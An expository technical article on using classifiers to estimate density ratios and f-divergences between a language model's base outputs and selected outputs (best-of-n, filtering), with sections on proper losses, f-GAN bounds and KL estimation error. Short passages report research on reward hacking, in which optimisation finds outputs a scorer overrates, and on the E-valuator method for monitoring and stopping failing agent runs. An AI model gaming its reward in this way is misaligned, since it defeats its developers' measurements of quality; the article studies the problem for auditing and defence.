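# Estimating density ratios with classifiers to compare a selected distribution with its base

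## Base distributions, selected distributions and the ratio between them

The density ratio of two probability distributions is the function that gives how many times as likely each possible outcome is under one distribution as under the other. Several fields use it, as *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues, 2021) describes. People who reweight a biased sample call it an importance weight, causal inference uses a rescaled version called the propensity score (the probability that a given person ends up in the treated group), and information theorists use it to compute how far apart two distributions are. Density ratio estimation is the problem of recovering this function from samples when the distributions' formulas are unknown. One popular method trains a classifier, a model that takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from one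 distribution rather than the other.

Often the second distribution grew out of the first. A company trains a language model, then filters its answers, or reranks them, or trains the model further on the ones people liked. The distribution of outputs before any of this is the base distribution, P. What comes out afterwards is the selected distribution, Q. For an output y the density ratio is w(y) = Q(y)/P(y), so w = 3 means that selection made y three times as common, and w = 0 means that y never gets through. (With a language model, both distributions usually depend on a prompt. As long as the prompts come from the same source before and after, their probabilities cancel, and it makes no difference whether one compares answers or prompt–answer pairs.)

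The average of w over the base distribution is 1, because the sum of P(y)·Q(y)/P(y) is the sum of Q(y). The average of any quantity g over selected outputs equals the average of w·g over base outputs. This second identity requires that P can produce every output in Q. Filtering guarantees this, since a filter can only pass on what the model wrote. Further training, by contrast, can make w very large on texts that the base model almost never writes.

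### Best-of-n

The clearest case is best-of-n sampling. A model independently writes n answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates them, and only the top-rated answer is kept. The scorer is usually a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers use the method throughout the post-training of frontier models. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) still describes it as a widely used way of steering a model without retraining it.

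Suppose the scores are continuous, so that ties never happen. Give each answer its quantile u, the fraction of base answers that score below it. Under P, u falls evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the scorer happens to measure. The best of n answers has a quantile below u only if all n of them do, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the winner's quantile a density of n·u^(n−1), against a density of 1 for an ordinary base answer, and so

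w = n·u^(n−1).

The formula does not depend on the model, the prompt or the scorer's preferences. For n = 16, an answer at the top of the ranking becomes 16 times as likely as before, one at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely, and the median answer only 1/2048 as likely. The likelihood is unchanged (w = 1) near the 83rd percentile.

### From a ratio to a single number

An f-divergence summarizes the ratio w as a single number. It is the average of f(w) over the base distribution P, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Because f is convex and w averages 1 under P, the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions coincide.

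Setting f(w) = w ln w gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which by the reweighting identity above equals the average of ln w over selected outputs. Gopalan, Narodytska and colleagues (2022) conclude in *KL Divergence Estimation with Multi-group Attribution* that measuring it requires modeling only the ratio, not P and Q separately. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n, ln w = ln n + (n−1)·ln u, and the average of ln u over winning answers is −1/n, so KL = ln n − (n−1)/n. At n = 16 that is 2.773 − 0.9375 = 1.835 nats, or 2.65 bits.

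The value of the KL divergence depends on its direction. Averaging ln(P/Q) over base answers, rather than ln w over selected answers, gives n − 1 − ln n, which is 12.2 nats at n = 16, because so many ordinary base answers are nearly absent from Q. Unless otherwise stated, "the KL divergence" means the average of ln w under Q.

The chi-squared divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under P, which equals the average of w under Q, minus one. It weighs large ratios far more heavily than KL does because it uses w directly instead of its logarithm. Total variation distance is half the average of the absolute value of w − 1 under P, and it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. For best-of-16, this difference is largest for the event that an answer scores above the 83rd percentile of base scores, which is true of about 17% of base answers and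 about 95% of winners.

The last column below shows a plain filter for comparison, which redraws until an answer lands in the top sixteenth of the base distribution. If a fraction a of base answers passes such a filter, w is 1/a for those answers and 0 for the rest, and the KL divergence is ln(1/a).

| Divergence | f(w) | Best-of-n | Best-of-16 | Top sixteenth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | w ln w | ln n − (n−1)/n | 1.835 nats | 2.773 nats |
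| Chi-squared | (w − 1)² | (n−1)²/(2n−1) | 7.26 | 15 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of w − 1 | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The largest ratio is 16 in both cases, but the filter moves the distribution further by every measure, because best-of-16 returns a mediocre answer whenever all sixteen draws are mediocre.

### What a bound on the shift is good for

People use samples from the base distribution P to estimate how often a model writes something harmful, or how accurate a reward model is on typical answers. They want these findings to hold after selection, but whether they do depends on the density ratio w.

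Suppose a failure occurs in one base answer in 10,000. Best-of-16 can make it at most 16 times as common, or 0.16%, because w never exceeds 16. The chi-squared divergence of 7.26 alone would allow a rate of up to 2.7%, since the change in any average is at most the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the variance under P. The KL divergence of 1.835 nats alone would allow about 26%, since the KL divergence between the failure's two rates cannot exceed that between the whole distributions. Total variation alone would allow 78%. Even a modest KL divergence can therefore allow a rare event to become much more common, so a cap on the ratio gives stronger protection.

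KL is more useful for bounding the averages of well-behaved quantities. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that if a score's tails under P are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, selection cannot raise its average by more than σ·√(2·KL). For best-of-16, this bound is 1.92σ. It is fairly tight when the scores are normally distributed, since the expected best of sixteen is then 1.77σ above the mean. The bound applies to any quantity that meets the tail condition, including properties that the scorer tracks badly. It is looser for quantities with heavier tails.

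The other concern is that developers measure the reward model's error on base answers, but the error that matters is on the selected answers. Huang and colleagues define coverage as the average of the ratio under the distribution one hopes to match, which equals the chi-squared divergence plus one. They prove that no selection method can guarantee a shortfall in true reward smaller than a quarter of √C times the reward model's root-mean-square error on base answers, where C (at least 16) is the coverage allowed. With C = 16, this limit equals the root-mean-square error itself. Sriraman and Block judge answers by how often they beat a base answer in a pairwise comparison, and their result is more favourable to best-of-n, which they find optimal up to a logarithmic factor when n is well chosen. But one term of their bound on the loss grows in proportion to n times the rate at which the scorer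 misorders pairs of base answers, and n is the largest value that the ratio w can take.

In reward hacking, selection finds the answers that the scorer overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and measured how the gold score changed as they optimised against an imperfect proxy. Optimising too far against the proxy lowers true performance. OpenAI's blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, from the same year, uses KL divergence to measure how much optimisation has been applied. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach a KL of about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same KL, because its KL grows only with the logarithm of n.

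### Where the formula fails

Text is discrete, so a model can write the same answer twice. Much of the literature had treated ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound when the set of possible outputs is finite. Their counterexample has two outputs, each with probability 1/2, and the scorer prefers the second. Best-of-n returns the first only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the probability of the preferred output under Q approaches 1, and its ratio to the base probability approaches 2. The KL divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693 nats, whereas the formula gives 1.835 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit.

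How far the formula overshoots depends on how often answers repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above δ, the overshoot is at most 2n(n−1)δ. For n = 16, it stays below 0.01 nats once δ is under about 1 in 50,000, a condition that long free-form answers should easily satisfy but short factual ones won't. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B model, the formula was still loose at an n of about 20 for prompts such as a request for the capital of France. Mroueh's versions for chi-squared and total variation are also upper bounds in general and are exact in the continuous case.

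Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimator, which followed the true KL divergence closely in their numerical examples. It requires only n and the winning answer's probability under P.

### When nobody has the probabilities

That input is often missing, because a company that sells access to a language model need not share the probability the model computes for each token (a word or fragment of one) it writes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, queried the models on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. The values also fluctuated between identical requests. Over more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes to the served model, and none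 of the providers they asked would give details. A figure for P may therefore no longer describe the served model a few months later.

Even full access to the model isn't enough to compute the ratio if the selection step is opaque. Suppose a filter keeps answer y with probability a(y), and keeps a fraction A of answers overall. Then w(y) = a(y)/A, because the model's own probabilities cancel. Nobody can write down a(y) if the filter is a team of human editors, a vendor's moderation system, or users deciding which answers to share. Sometimes a by-product of the selection process helps. For a filter that redraws until an answer passes, Beirami and colleagues prove that if M is the number of draws, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) has an expected value of exactly the KL divergence. But this works only for someone who can see M, and an outsider sees only the accepted answers.

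Pipelines with several steps raise a different difficulty. Suppose one model writes a draft, a second criticises it and a third rewrites it. Even if we can compute the probability of each step's output, the probability of the final text is a sum over every draft and criticism that could have led to it. That sum has too many terms to compute unless the texts are very short.

The same thing happens when a system acts in an environment and the outputs of interest are the situations it brings about. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) optimised for a flawed objective that put weight on the cost of insulin gave slightly less insulin than the base policy. The two policies' individual actions looked nearly alike, but under the optimised policy the patients' glucose levels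 ended up far outside the healthy range. Anyone running the policies can compute their action probabilities, but comparing those probabilities reveals almost none of this difference in outcomes. The divergence between the distributions of states has no closed form, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate it for use in a chi-squared penalty to discourage reward hacking.

In all of these cases, people can still collect outputs from both the base system and the selected one. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) frames the auditor's problem this way, as testing whether two distributions are equal given samples from a reference distribution and from a commercial service. We already know that a system that has gone through selection differs from its base. It is harder to tell how much they differ and on which outputs, so the question is what we can learn about w from samples alone.

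## How a classifier's output becomes a density ratio

Suppose an auditor pools base and selected answers, labels each by origin (0 for base, 1 for selected), and trains a classifier to predict the label from the text. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, simple algebra converts them into the ratio w.

Let π be the share of selected answers in the pile. An answer drawn from the pile is a selected y with probability πQ(y) and a base y with probability (1 − π)P(y). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given y came from the selected sample is

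c(y) = πQ(y) / (πQ(y) + (1 − π)P(y)).

Dividing c by 1 − c removes the denominator and leaves the odds, c/(1 − c) = w(y)·π/(1 − π). With two samples of equal size the last factor is 1, and so

w = c/(1 − c).

For best-of-16, the ideal classifier's probability that an answer came from the selected distribution is 94% for an answer at the top of the ranking, 77% for one at the 90th percentile and 0.05% for the median answer. An answer with a probability of exactly 50% is as common after selection as before.

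When the two samples differ in size, the odds must be multiplied by the number of base samples divided by the number of selected ones. This is often necessary because base answers are usually easier to collect. With 16,000 base answers and 1,000 best-of-16 winners, for example, the classifier gives the top answer a probability of 50%. Its odds are then 1, which would wrongly imply that selection had not changed the answer's density. Multiplying by 16 gives the correct ratio. On a log scale, the correction adds a constant, here ln 16 = 2.77, to the logit (the logarithm of the odds). Without it, the estimated KL divergence of best-of-16 would be 1.835 − 2.773 = −0.94 nats, which is impossible because KL divergence cannot be negative.

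The answers labelled 0 must also be a sample from the base distribution, so they can't be just the answers a filter rejects. If a filter passes only the top sixteenth of answers, accepted and rejected answers never overlap. A classifier could separate them perfectly, giving accepted answers infinite odds, although the density ratio w never exceeds 16. The classifier should instead compare the accepted answers with everything the model wrote, accepted or not. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, pool the two groups in the same way when they apply their method to data that has passed through a selection step.

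### Why log loss works

Nobody can show the classifier the true probability c. The training data contain only labels, so the loss function has to make the true probability the best thing to output. Log loss charges −ln c when the answer turns out to be selected and −ln(1 − c) when it turns out to be base. If the true probability at some y is c*, the expected charge for outputting c is

−c* ln c − (1 − c*) ln(1 − c).

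The function is convex and its derivative is zero only at c = c*, so c* is its only minimizer. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper.

Many reasonable-looking losses lack this property. Absolute error is 1 − c for a selected answer and c for a base one, so the expected loss is linear in c. It is minimized at c = 1 when c* is above one half and at c = 0 when c* is below. A classifier trained this way might separate selected answers from base ones very well, but its output would show only whether w is above or below 1.

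The argument treats each y separately, which requires unlimited data and a classifier that can output any probability at any y. Real classifiers are trained on finite data and are less flexible, and their odds can be miscalibrated.

### From case–control studies to proper losses

The method predates its use in machine learning. In a case–control study, epidemiologists recruit people with and without a disease, in whatever numbers are convenient, and use logistic regression to relate the disease to risk factors. Logistic regression models the logit as a weighted sum of features plus a constant, the intercept. Bickel and colleagues point to a similar formula in 1979 work by Prentice and Pyke. Qin's *Inferences for case-control and semiparametric two-sample density ratio models* (1998) treated case–control data as two samples whose density ratio has a known form.

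Cheng and Chu (2004), in *Semiparametric density estimation under a two-sample density ratio model*, write the model as Q(t) = P(t)·exp(α + r(t)β), where r(t) is a list of chosen features. They leave P unspecified. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a point came from Q rather than P follows a logistic regression with the same slopes β, and the class sizes affect only the intercept. So in a disease study, the share of people with the disease need not match the population's for the slopes to be right.

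Cheng and Chu also found that the ratio lets each sample improve the density estimate for the other. Where w = 3 and the samples are equal in size, their estimate of the base density has a quarter of the variance of an ordinary estimate from the base sample alone. This depends on using the right features. To test whether the features are right, they compare the two estimates of the base density and reject the model if the estimates differ too much.

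Bickel and colleagues needed the density ratio to reweight training examples in problems such as spam filtering, where a classifier's training data differ from the data it will be used on. They showed that one only has to model a single binary variable, the label for which sample an example came from. The usual approach had been to estimate both densities first.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, used the ratio to recover a density. They generate noise from a known distribution, train a logistic classifier to tell real data from noise, and multiply the resulting ratio by the noise density. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012) proves that with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, the density estimate that minimizes log loss is the true density. The estimate therefore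 integrates to 1 at the optimum, even though training doesn't require it to. For base and selected distributions, this means that the estimated ratio ŵ averages 1 under P at the optimum, also without a constraint.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen also worked out how the noise affects accuracy. The noise must cover every region where the data occur, and it should resemble the data, because the classifier learns little when the two are easy to tell apart. If the model is correctly specified and normalised, and the noise is distributed exactly like the data, the variance of the estimated parameters is twice that of maximum likelihood with one noise sample per data point, and 1.1 times with ten. Here the base distribution is the noise. An auditor can't choose it, but can often easily draw more samples from it.

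All of this left open how good an imperfect estimate is. A small error in c near 1 becomes a large error in the odds: 0.99 gives a ratio of 99, and 0.999 gives 999. Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, answered with an exact identity for essentially every strictly proper loss. With balanced classes, a classifier's excess loss over the best possible one equals half the average, under P, of a Bregman divergence between w and ŵ. For a convex function F, this divergence is

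F(w) − F(ŵ) − F′(ŵ)(w − ŵ),

the height of F at w above its tangent line drawn at ŵ. It is zero when the estimate is right. Log loss corresponds to F(w) = w ln w − (1 + w) ln(1 + w). Driving down the classification loss therefore drives down a definite error in the ratio.

Different losses give different F. For small errors the divergence is about half of F″(w)·(w − ŵ)², so F″ determines how heavily a loss weights errors in each range of ratios. The table includes two losses designed for ratios, the KL importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) and least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), which Menon and Ong show are also proper losses.

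| Loss | Weight on errors near ratio w | Weight at w = 16 relative to w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the probability | 1/(1 + w)³ | 1/614 |
| Log loss | 1/(w(1 + w)) | 1/136 |
| Exponential loss | 1/w^(3/2) | 1/64 |
| KLIEP | 1/w | 1/16 |
| LSIF | 1 | 1 |

Log loss gives little weight to absolute errors at large ratios, but it penalises a 10% error at w = 16 nearly twice as much as a 10% error at w = 1. It seems a sensible match for the KL divergence, which depends on ln w and is therefore sensitive to proportional errors. LSIF is a better match for the chi-squared divergence, which depends on w itself. LSIF chooses ŵ to minimise the average of ŵ²/2 over base samples minus the average of ŵ over selected ones, which amounts to minimising the squared error of the ratio under P. Menon and Ong note that the choice of loss would not matter with enough data and a rich enough classifier,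 but that in practice one expects to have neither.

### Why a ratio can be easier to learn than two densities

Estimating P and Q separately and dividing is an alternative that tends to work badly, as Hines and Miles (2026) explain in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*. Density estimates get worse as the number of variables grows, and dividing by a small estimated probability magnifies its error. If the true base probability is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.0005, the estimated ratio is doubled.

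The ratio also takes much less to learn than the two densities, because whatever P and Q have in common cancels. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) gives an example with two normal distributions of variance 1, centred at m and −m. Each log density is quadratic in x, but the squared terms cancel in the difference, leaving 2mx, a straight line that logistic regression can represent exactly. The difference in size grows with dimension. Two normal distributions in 100 dimensions with a common covariance matrix take 5,250 numbers to describe (two means of 100 each and 5,050 covariances), while their log ratio takes 101.

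Best-of-n is an extreme case of a density ratio being simpler than the distributions it compares. A model of the base distribution P has to capture grammar, facts, style and everything else that goes into an answer, but the log ratio depends only on u, the answer's quantile under the scorer. Someone who can see u could fit a logistic regression with ln u as its only feature and, for n = 16 and balanced classes, should find a slope near n − 1 = 15 and an intercept near ln n = 2.77. The task is harder for someone who sees only the text, because the classifier must learn which answers the scorer ranks highly, but that is still much easier than learning to write the answers.

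Sometimes one can choose the two samples so that shared factors cancel. In *Your copula is a classifier in disguise*, Huk, Steel and Dutta (2025) do this to model the dependence among many variables, such as temperatures at thousands of weather stations. They train a classifier to tell real joint observations from artificial ones in which each variable keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. The individual distributions cancel in the ratio, so the classifier has to learn only the dependence. They also split the ratio into two factors, computing one exactly from a normal distribution with roughly the right correlations and using the classifier to estimate the other. An auditor who knows the ratio for one step of a selection pipeline could likewise use it as the exact factor and estimate the rest with a classifier.

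The ratio can still be hard to estimate. If selection favours answers with some intricate hidden property, that property is in Q but not in P, so it stays in the ratio.

### A procedure with separate samples

A flexible classifier can memorise its training data and give every selected answer in it a probability near 1, even when Q and P are identical. Averaging ln ŵ over those same answers would then give a large estimate for a divergence that is actually zero. Averaging over fresh samples prevents this error, and the lower-bound guarantees for such estimates require fresh samples.

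1. Collect base and selected answers to prompts from the same source. Label base answers 0 and selected answers 1.
2. Set aside some of the prompts, with all their answers, for evaluation. Splitting by prompt keeps near-duplicates from landing on both sides.
3. Train the classifier on the rest with log loss. Make any choices about its size or training time with a further split of the training data.
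4. For each evaluation answer, compute ŵ = (n_P/n_Q)·c/(1 − c), where n_P and n_Q are the numbers of base and selected answers used in training. If the training loss already gives the two classes equal total weight, leave out the factor n_P/n_Q.
5. Average ln ŵ over the selected evaluation answers to get a first estimate of the KL divergence.
6. Average ŵ over the base evaluation answers to get the normaliser Z. The true ratio gives 1, so a value far from 1 means that something has gone wrong.

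Step 6 would catch a forgotten class-size correction at once. With 16 base answers for every selected one, the uncorrected odds average 1/16.

### What accuracy and log loss reveal

The evaluation answers also give the classifier's accuracy and its log loss, and each has an exact link to a divergence. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of selected answers that the classifier labels correctly and the same share for base answers. If it calls every answer in some set E selected, it is right on a fraction Q(E) of selected answers and 1 − P(E) of base answers. The average is 1/2 + (Q(E) − P(E))/2. Total variation distance is the largest value that Q(E) − P(E) can take, so the best possible balanced accuracy is

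(1 + total variation)/2.

For best-of-16, which has a total variation of 0.78, this comes to 0.89. The formula also converts any classifier's accuracy into a lower bound on total variation. An accuracy of 75%, for example, implies a total variation of at least 0.5, up to sampling error in the evaluation.

For log loss, again give the two classes equal weight. The ideal classifier outputs Q/(P + Q), and its average loss is

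−½·(average of ln[Q/(P + Q)] under Q) − ½·(average of ln[P/(P + Q)] under P).

Let M = (P + Q)/2 be the even mixture. Then Q/(P + Q) is half of Q/M, and P/(P + Q) is half of P/M. Substituting these into the best classifier's expected log loss gives ln 2 minus the average of the KL divergences from Q to M and from P to M. That average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A classifier that always outputs 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so no classifier can reduce the loss below this by more than the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

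Neither Q/M nor P/M can exceed 2, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2. Total variation never exceeds 1. Both therefore level off as the distributions separate, while the KL divergence keeps growing.

| n in best-of-n | KL (nats) | Best balanced accuracy | Lowest balanced log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 62.5% | 0.639 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 89.0% | 0.273 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 98.7% | 0.046 |
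| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.99% | 0.0006 |

Between the last two rows, the KL divergence more than doubles, while accuracy rises by only slightly more than one percentage point. An accuracy of 99% therefore shows that selection has moved the distribution a long way, but it is almost no help in estimating how far.

A score near chance can also mislead. Suppose 1% of selected answers contain a phrase that the base model writes once in 100 million answers, and the distributions otherwise agree. The density ratio for those answers is a million, and the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000. Yet no classifier can exceed 50.5% balanced accuracy or get its log loss below 0.690 nats, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Both scores mostly reflect typical answers, while the distributions differ on rare ones.

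### Ratios between failed and successful agent runs

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses estimated density ratios to monitor AI agents. An agent carries out a task in steps, and a second model, the verifier, scores each step. To stop runs that are going to fail without stopping many that would succeed, the method compares the verifier's scores in failed and successful runs. Successful runs take the place of P and failed runs take the place of Q, although neither group is a selection from the other.

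The paper's method trains a separate logistic regression at each step on the scores so far, converts its output to odds, and corrects for the overall shares of success and failure. The correction matters because a low probability of success can be weak evidence of failure when success is rare. In one of the paper's examples, a verifier accurately gives 99% of runs a success probability of 0.5% and the other 1% a probability of 50%. Stopping every run that scores below 1% would stop about half of the runs that were going to succeed. A score of 0.5% is only twice as common among failures as among successes, so its corrected ratio is 2.

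If the ratios were exact, choosing the threshold would require no data. Under successful runs, the ratio averages 1 at every step, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Estimated ratios lose this guarantee, so Sadhuka and colleagues split their labelled runs in half, fit the ratios on one half and set the threshold on the other. They rank the successful runs in the second half by their highest ratio and place the threshold high enough in that ranking to allow for chance. To hold the false alarm rate to 10% overall, they aim for 9% and leave a 1% chance of missing that aim. This takes at least 49 successful runs, and with fewer the method never stops any run.

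They tested this on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks with three agents, using 20% of the runs for fitting and the rest for testing. A few hundred labelled runs were enough to estimate the ratios. With 100, the ratios became noisier, though the false alarm rate stayed within its limit on the mathematics set where they tried this. On the question-answering set HotpotQA, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%, the method caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. Applying the same kind of threshold to the raw verifier scores caught only 36% of failing runs. On the MATH set, stopping runs early kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

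These results show that a simple classifier can learn a useful ratio from little data, at least when its input is a short list of scores. They are weaker evidence that the ratios are numerically accurate, because if every estimate were ten times too large, the threshold would also be ten times larger and the method would stop exactly the same runs. Sadhuka and colleagues also tried a variant of the fixed 1/α threshold, which does depend on the ratios' actual values. It exceeded the permitted false alarm rate on four of the six sets, which they attribute to errors in the estimated ratios. A KL estimate also depends on these values, and it would shift by 2.3 nats if every ratio were ten times too large.

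## Divergence as a search over test functions

A classifier's ratios may be wrong, so an auditor would prefer an estimate of the divergence that errs in a known direction however the classifier fails. Such an estimate can be derived from the fact that a convex function never falls below its tangent lines.

### From tangent lines to a lower bound

Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, turned this fact into a way of estimating f-divergences from samples. Take the convex function f that defines the divergence. Among the straight lines of slope t that stay at or below f, the highest is ut − f*(t), where

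f*(t) = the largest value of ut − f(u) over all u.

Mathematicians call f* the convex conjugate of f. By its definition, f(u) ≥ ut − f*(t) for every u and every t. Now let T be any function that assigns a number to each output, and put u = w(y) and t = T(y):

f(w(y)) ≥ w(y)·T(y) − f*(T(y)).

Average both sides over the base distribution. The left side becomes the divergence. On the right, the average of w·T under P equals the average of T under Q, by the reweighting identity. Writing E_P and E_Q for averages under the two distributions,

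D_f(Q||P) ≥ E_Q[T] − E_P[f*(T)].

The right-hand side does not contain the unknown ratio, so we can estimate it from samples alone. The inequality holds for any test function T and becomes an equality when T = f′(w), because each tangent line then touches f at the true ratio. The divergence is therefore the maximum of the right-hand side over all T, and we can estimate the divergence by searching for the T that attains this maximum.

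| Divergence | f(w) | f*(T) | Allowed T | Best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | w ln w | e^(T−1) | any | 1 + ln w |
| Reverse KL (P from Q) | −ln w | −1 − ln(−T) | below 0 | −1/w |
| Chi-squared | (w − 1)² | T + T²/4 | any | 2(w − 1) |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[w ln w − (1 + w) ln((1 + w)/2)] | −½ ln(2 − e^(2T)) | below ½ ln 2 | ½ ln(2w/(1 + w)) |

Given an estimated ratio ŵ, the natural choice of test function is T = f′(ŵ). The bound is then lower than the true divergence by the average, under P, of the Bregman divergence generated by f between w and ŵ. Raising the bound therefore improves the ratio estimate by reducing this average. For the chi-squared divergence, this is least-squares importance fitting.

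Ordinary classifier training is also a search of this kind. If c is the classifier's output and T = ½ ln(2c), the Jensen–Shannon bound equals ln 2 minus the balanced log loss. Restricting T to the values ½ and −½ gives the link between accuracy and total variation in the same way.

A test function need not resemble a ratio at all. Birrell, Katsoulakis and Pantazis (2020), in *Optimizing Variational Representations of Divergences and Accelerating their Statistical Estimation*, take a function φ and find the rescaling and shift of it that give the highest chi-squared bound. The result is

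(E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ])² / (variance of φ under P).

Any measured change in an average, such as the average length of answers, therefore gives a lower bound on the chi-squared divergence. For best-of-16, if φ is the quantile u, its mean is 16/17 among winners and 1/2 among base answers, and its base variance is 1/12. This gives a lower bound of 2.34, compared with the true value of 7.26.

### f-GAN and the reviewers' objection

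A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples, usually images, and the discriminator learns to tell those samples from real data. Training adjusts the generator to make this harder. Nobody can compute the probability that the generator produces a given image, so comparing its distribution with the real one has to rely on samples, as with an opaque selection step.

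In *f-GAN*, Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) recognised the original GAN discriminator loss as a case of the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan bound and extended the method to other f-divergences. Thickstun's lecture notes, *Generative Adversarial Nets*, work through the algebra for the original loss, which is a classifier's log loss with the sign reversed. Here the real data take the place of Q and the generator takes the place of P, so training can now change P.

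One obstacle was that T must stay in its allowed range, while the raw output v of a neural network can be any number. Their solution was a final activation function for each divergence. For KL and chi-squared it leaves v alone. For reverse KL it is −e^(−v), which is always negative, and for Jensen–Shannon, as scaled in the table above, it is ½ ln 2 − ½ ln(1 + e^(−v)). In these last two cases the best v is simply ln w, the quantity that a balanced classifier's logit estimates. (Anyone copying formulas from *f-GAN* should know that its Jensen–Shannon function lacks the factor of ½, and so gives twice the divergence printed beside it. The chi-squared integral has the two densities the wrong way round.)

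Training adjusts the discriminator to raise E_Q[T] − E_P[f*(T)] and the generator to lower it. Nowozin and colleagues tested this by fitting a single normal distribution to a one-dimensional mixture of normal distributions, a problem small enough to check by numerical integration. Their discriminator had two hidden layers of 64 units. For KL, the trained bound was 0.2801, while numerical integration gave 0.2831 as the lowest divergence achievable by any normal distribution. Across five divergences, the bound ended between 1% and 10% below the corresponding minimum. With a discriminator of this size, the search can evidently come close to the true divergence in one dimension.

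In the published NIPS reviews of *f-GAN* (2016), two reviewers objected that the generator is meant to reduce a divergence but is trained to reduce a lower bound on it. One contrasted this with variational methods that maximize a likelihood by raising a lower bound on it, where progress on the bound does guarantee something. The other, who recommended acceptance, wrote that "the bound goes the wrong way" and warned that training might fail to converge. Poole, Alemi and colleagues made the same point in *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (2016), noting that the objective can improve either because the divergence has shrunk or because the bound has become looser. For example, if a discriminator for text looks only at length, a generator could bring the bound down to zero by matching the lengths of real documents, even if every word were wrong.

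*Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) gives the best mathematical reply. If the discriminator is optimal for the current generator, the bound equals the true divergence at the generator's current parameters and does not exceed it elsewhere. Two smooth curves that touch without crossing have the same slope where they touch, so a small step that lowers the bound lowers the true divergence at the same rate. The discriminator then needs retraining for the new generator. Shannon and colleagues claim only approximate minimisation, because real discriminators are never quite optimal. They also trained a GAN whose generator parameters they could observe directly, and it settled where their theory predicted.

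That reply explains how the method can work, but it doesn't show that successful GANs work this way. *GANs beyond divergence minimization* (2018) reports that the discriminator's objective became positive after the discriminator's turn and negative after the generator's, although a divergence can't be negative. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) describes GANs that learned when the gradient of the divergence would have been useless. So the success of GANs is poor evidence that their training losses measure a divergence well.

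The objection seems right about guarantees, which auditors need, though it matters less for using GANs to generate images. Once someone has optimised a system against a particular discriminator, that discriminator's bound may be very loose, so the auditor should train a new one before relying on the estimate. Poole and colleagues propose an alternative objective that plugs the estimated ratio into the definition of a divergence. This avoids minimising a lower bound, but they note that the result is not necessarily a bound in either direction.

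### The gap between a KL estimate and the truth

For KL, simple algebra shows exactly where an estimate goes wrong. Dividing ŵ by its base average Z gives a ratio that averages 1, so Q̂ = ŵP/Z is a proper distribution. It is the base distribution reweighted as the classifier recommends. Since ŵ = Z·Q̂/P,

ln ŵ = ln(Q/P) − ln(Q/Q̂) + ln Z.

Averaging over the selected distribution gives

E_Q[ln ŵ] = KL(Q||P) − KL(Q||Q̂) + ln Z.

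The left-hand side is the plain plug-in estimate from step 5 above, and it contains two errors. KL(Q||Q̂) measures the error in the shape of the estimated ratio. It is never negative, so it can only lower the estimate. The scale error, ln Z, can have either sign. The estimate is too high whenever ln Z is larger than the shape error. The two errors can also cancel, so a bad ratio can give the right answer by chance.

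The Donsker–Varadhan form, which comes from the theory of large deviations, removes the scale error:

E_Q[ln ŵ] − ln Z = KL(Q||P) − KL(Q||Q̂).

Gopalan and colleagues prove this identity for estimates within a subgroup of the data. They use the term "soundness" for the property of never overstating the divergence. The Donsker–Varadhan value is negative when the reweighted distribution Q̂ is further from Q than P was. They also consider averaging the log ratio over Q̂ instead of Q. That version is never negative, but it can exceed the true divergence.

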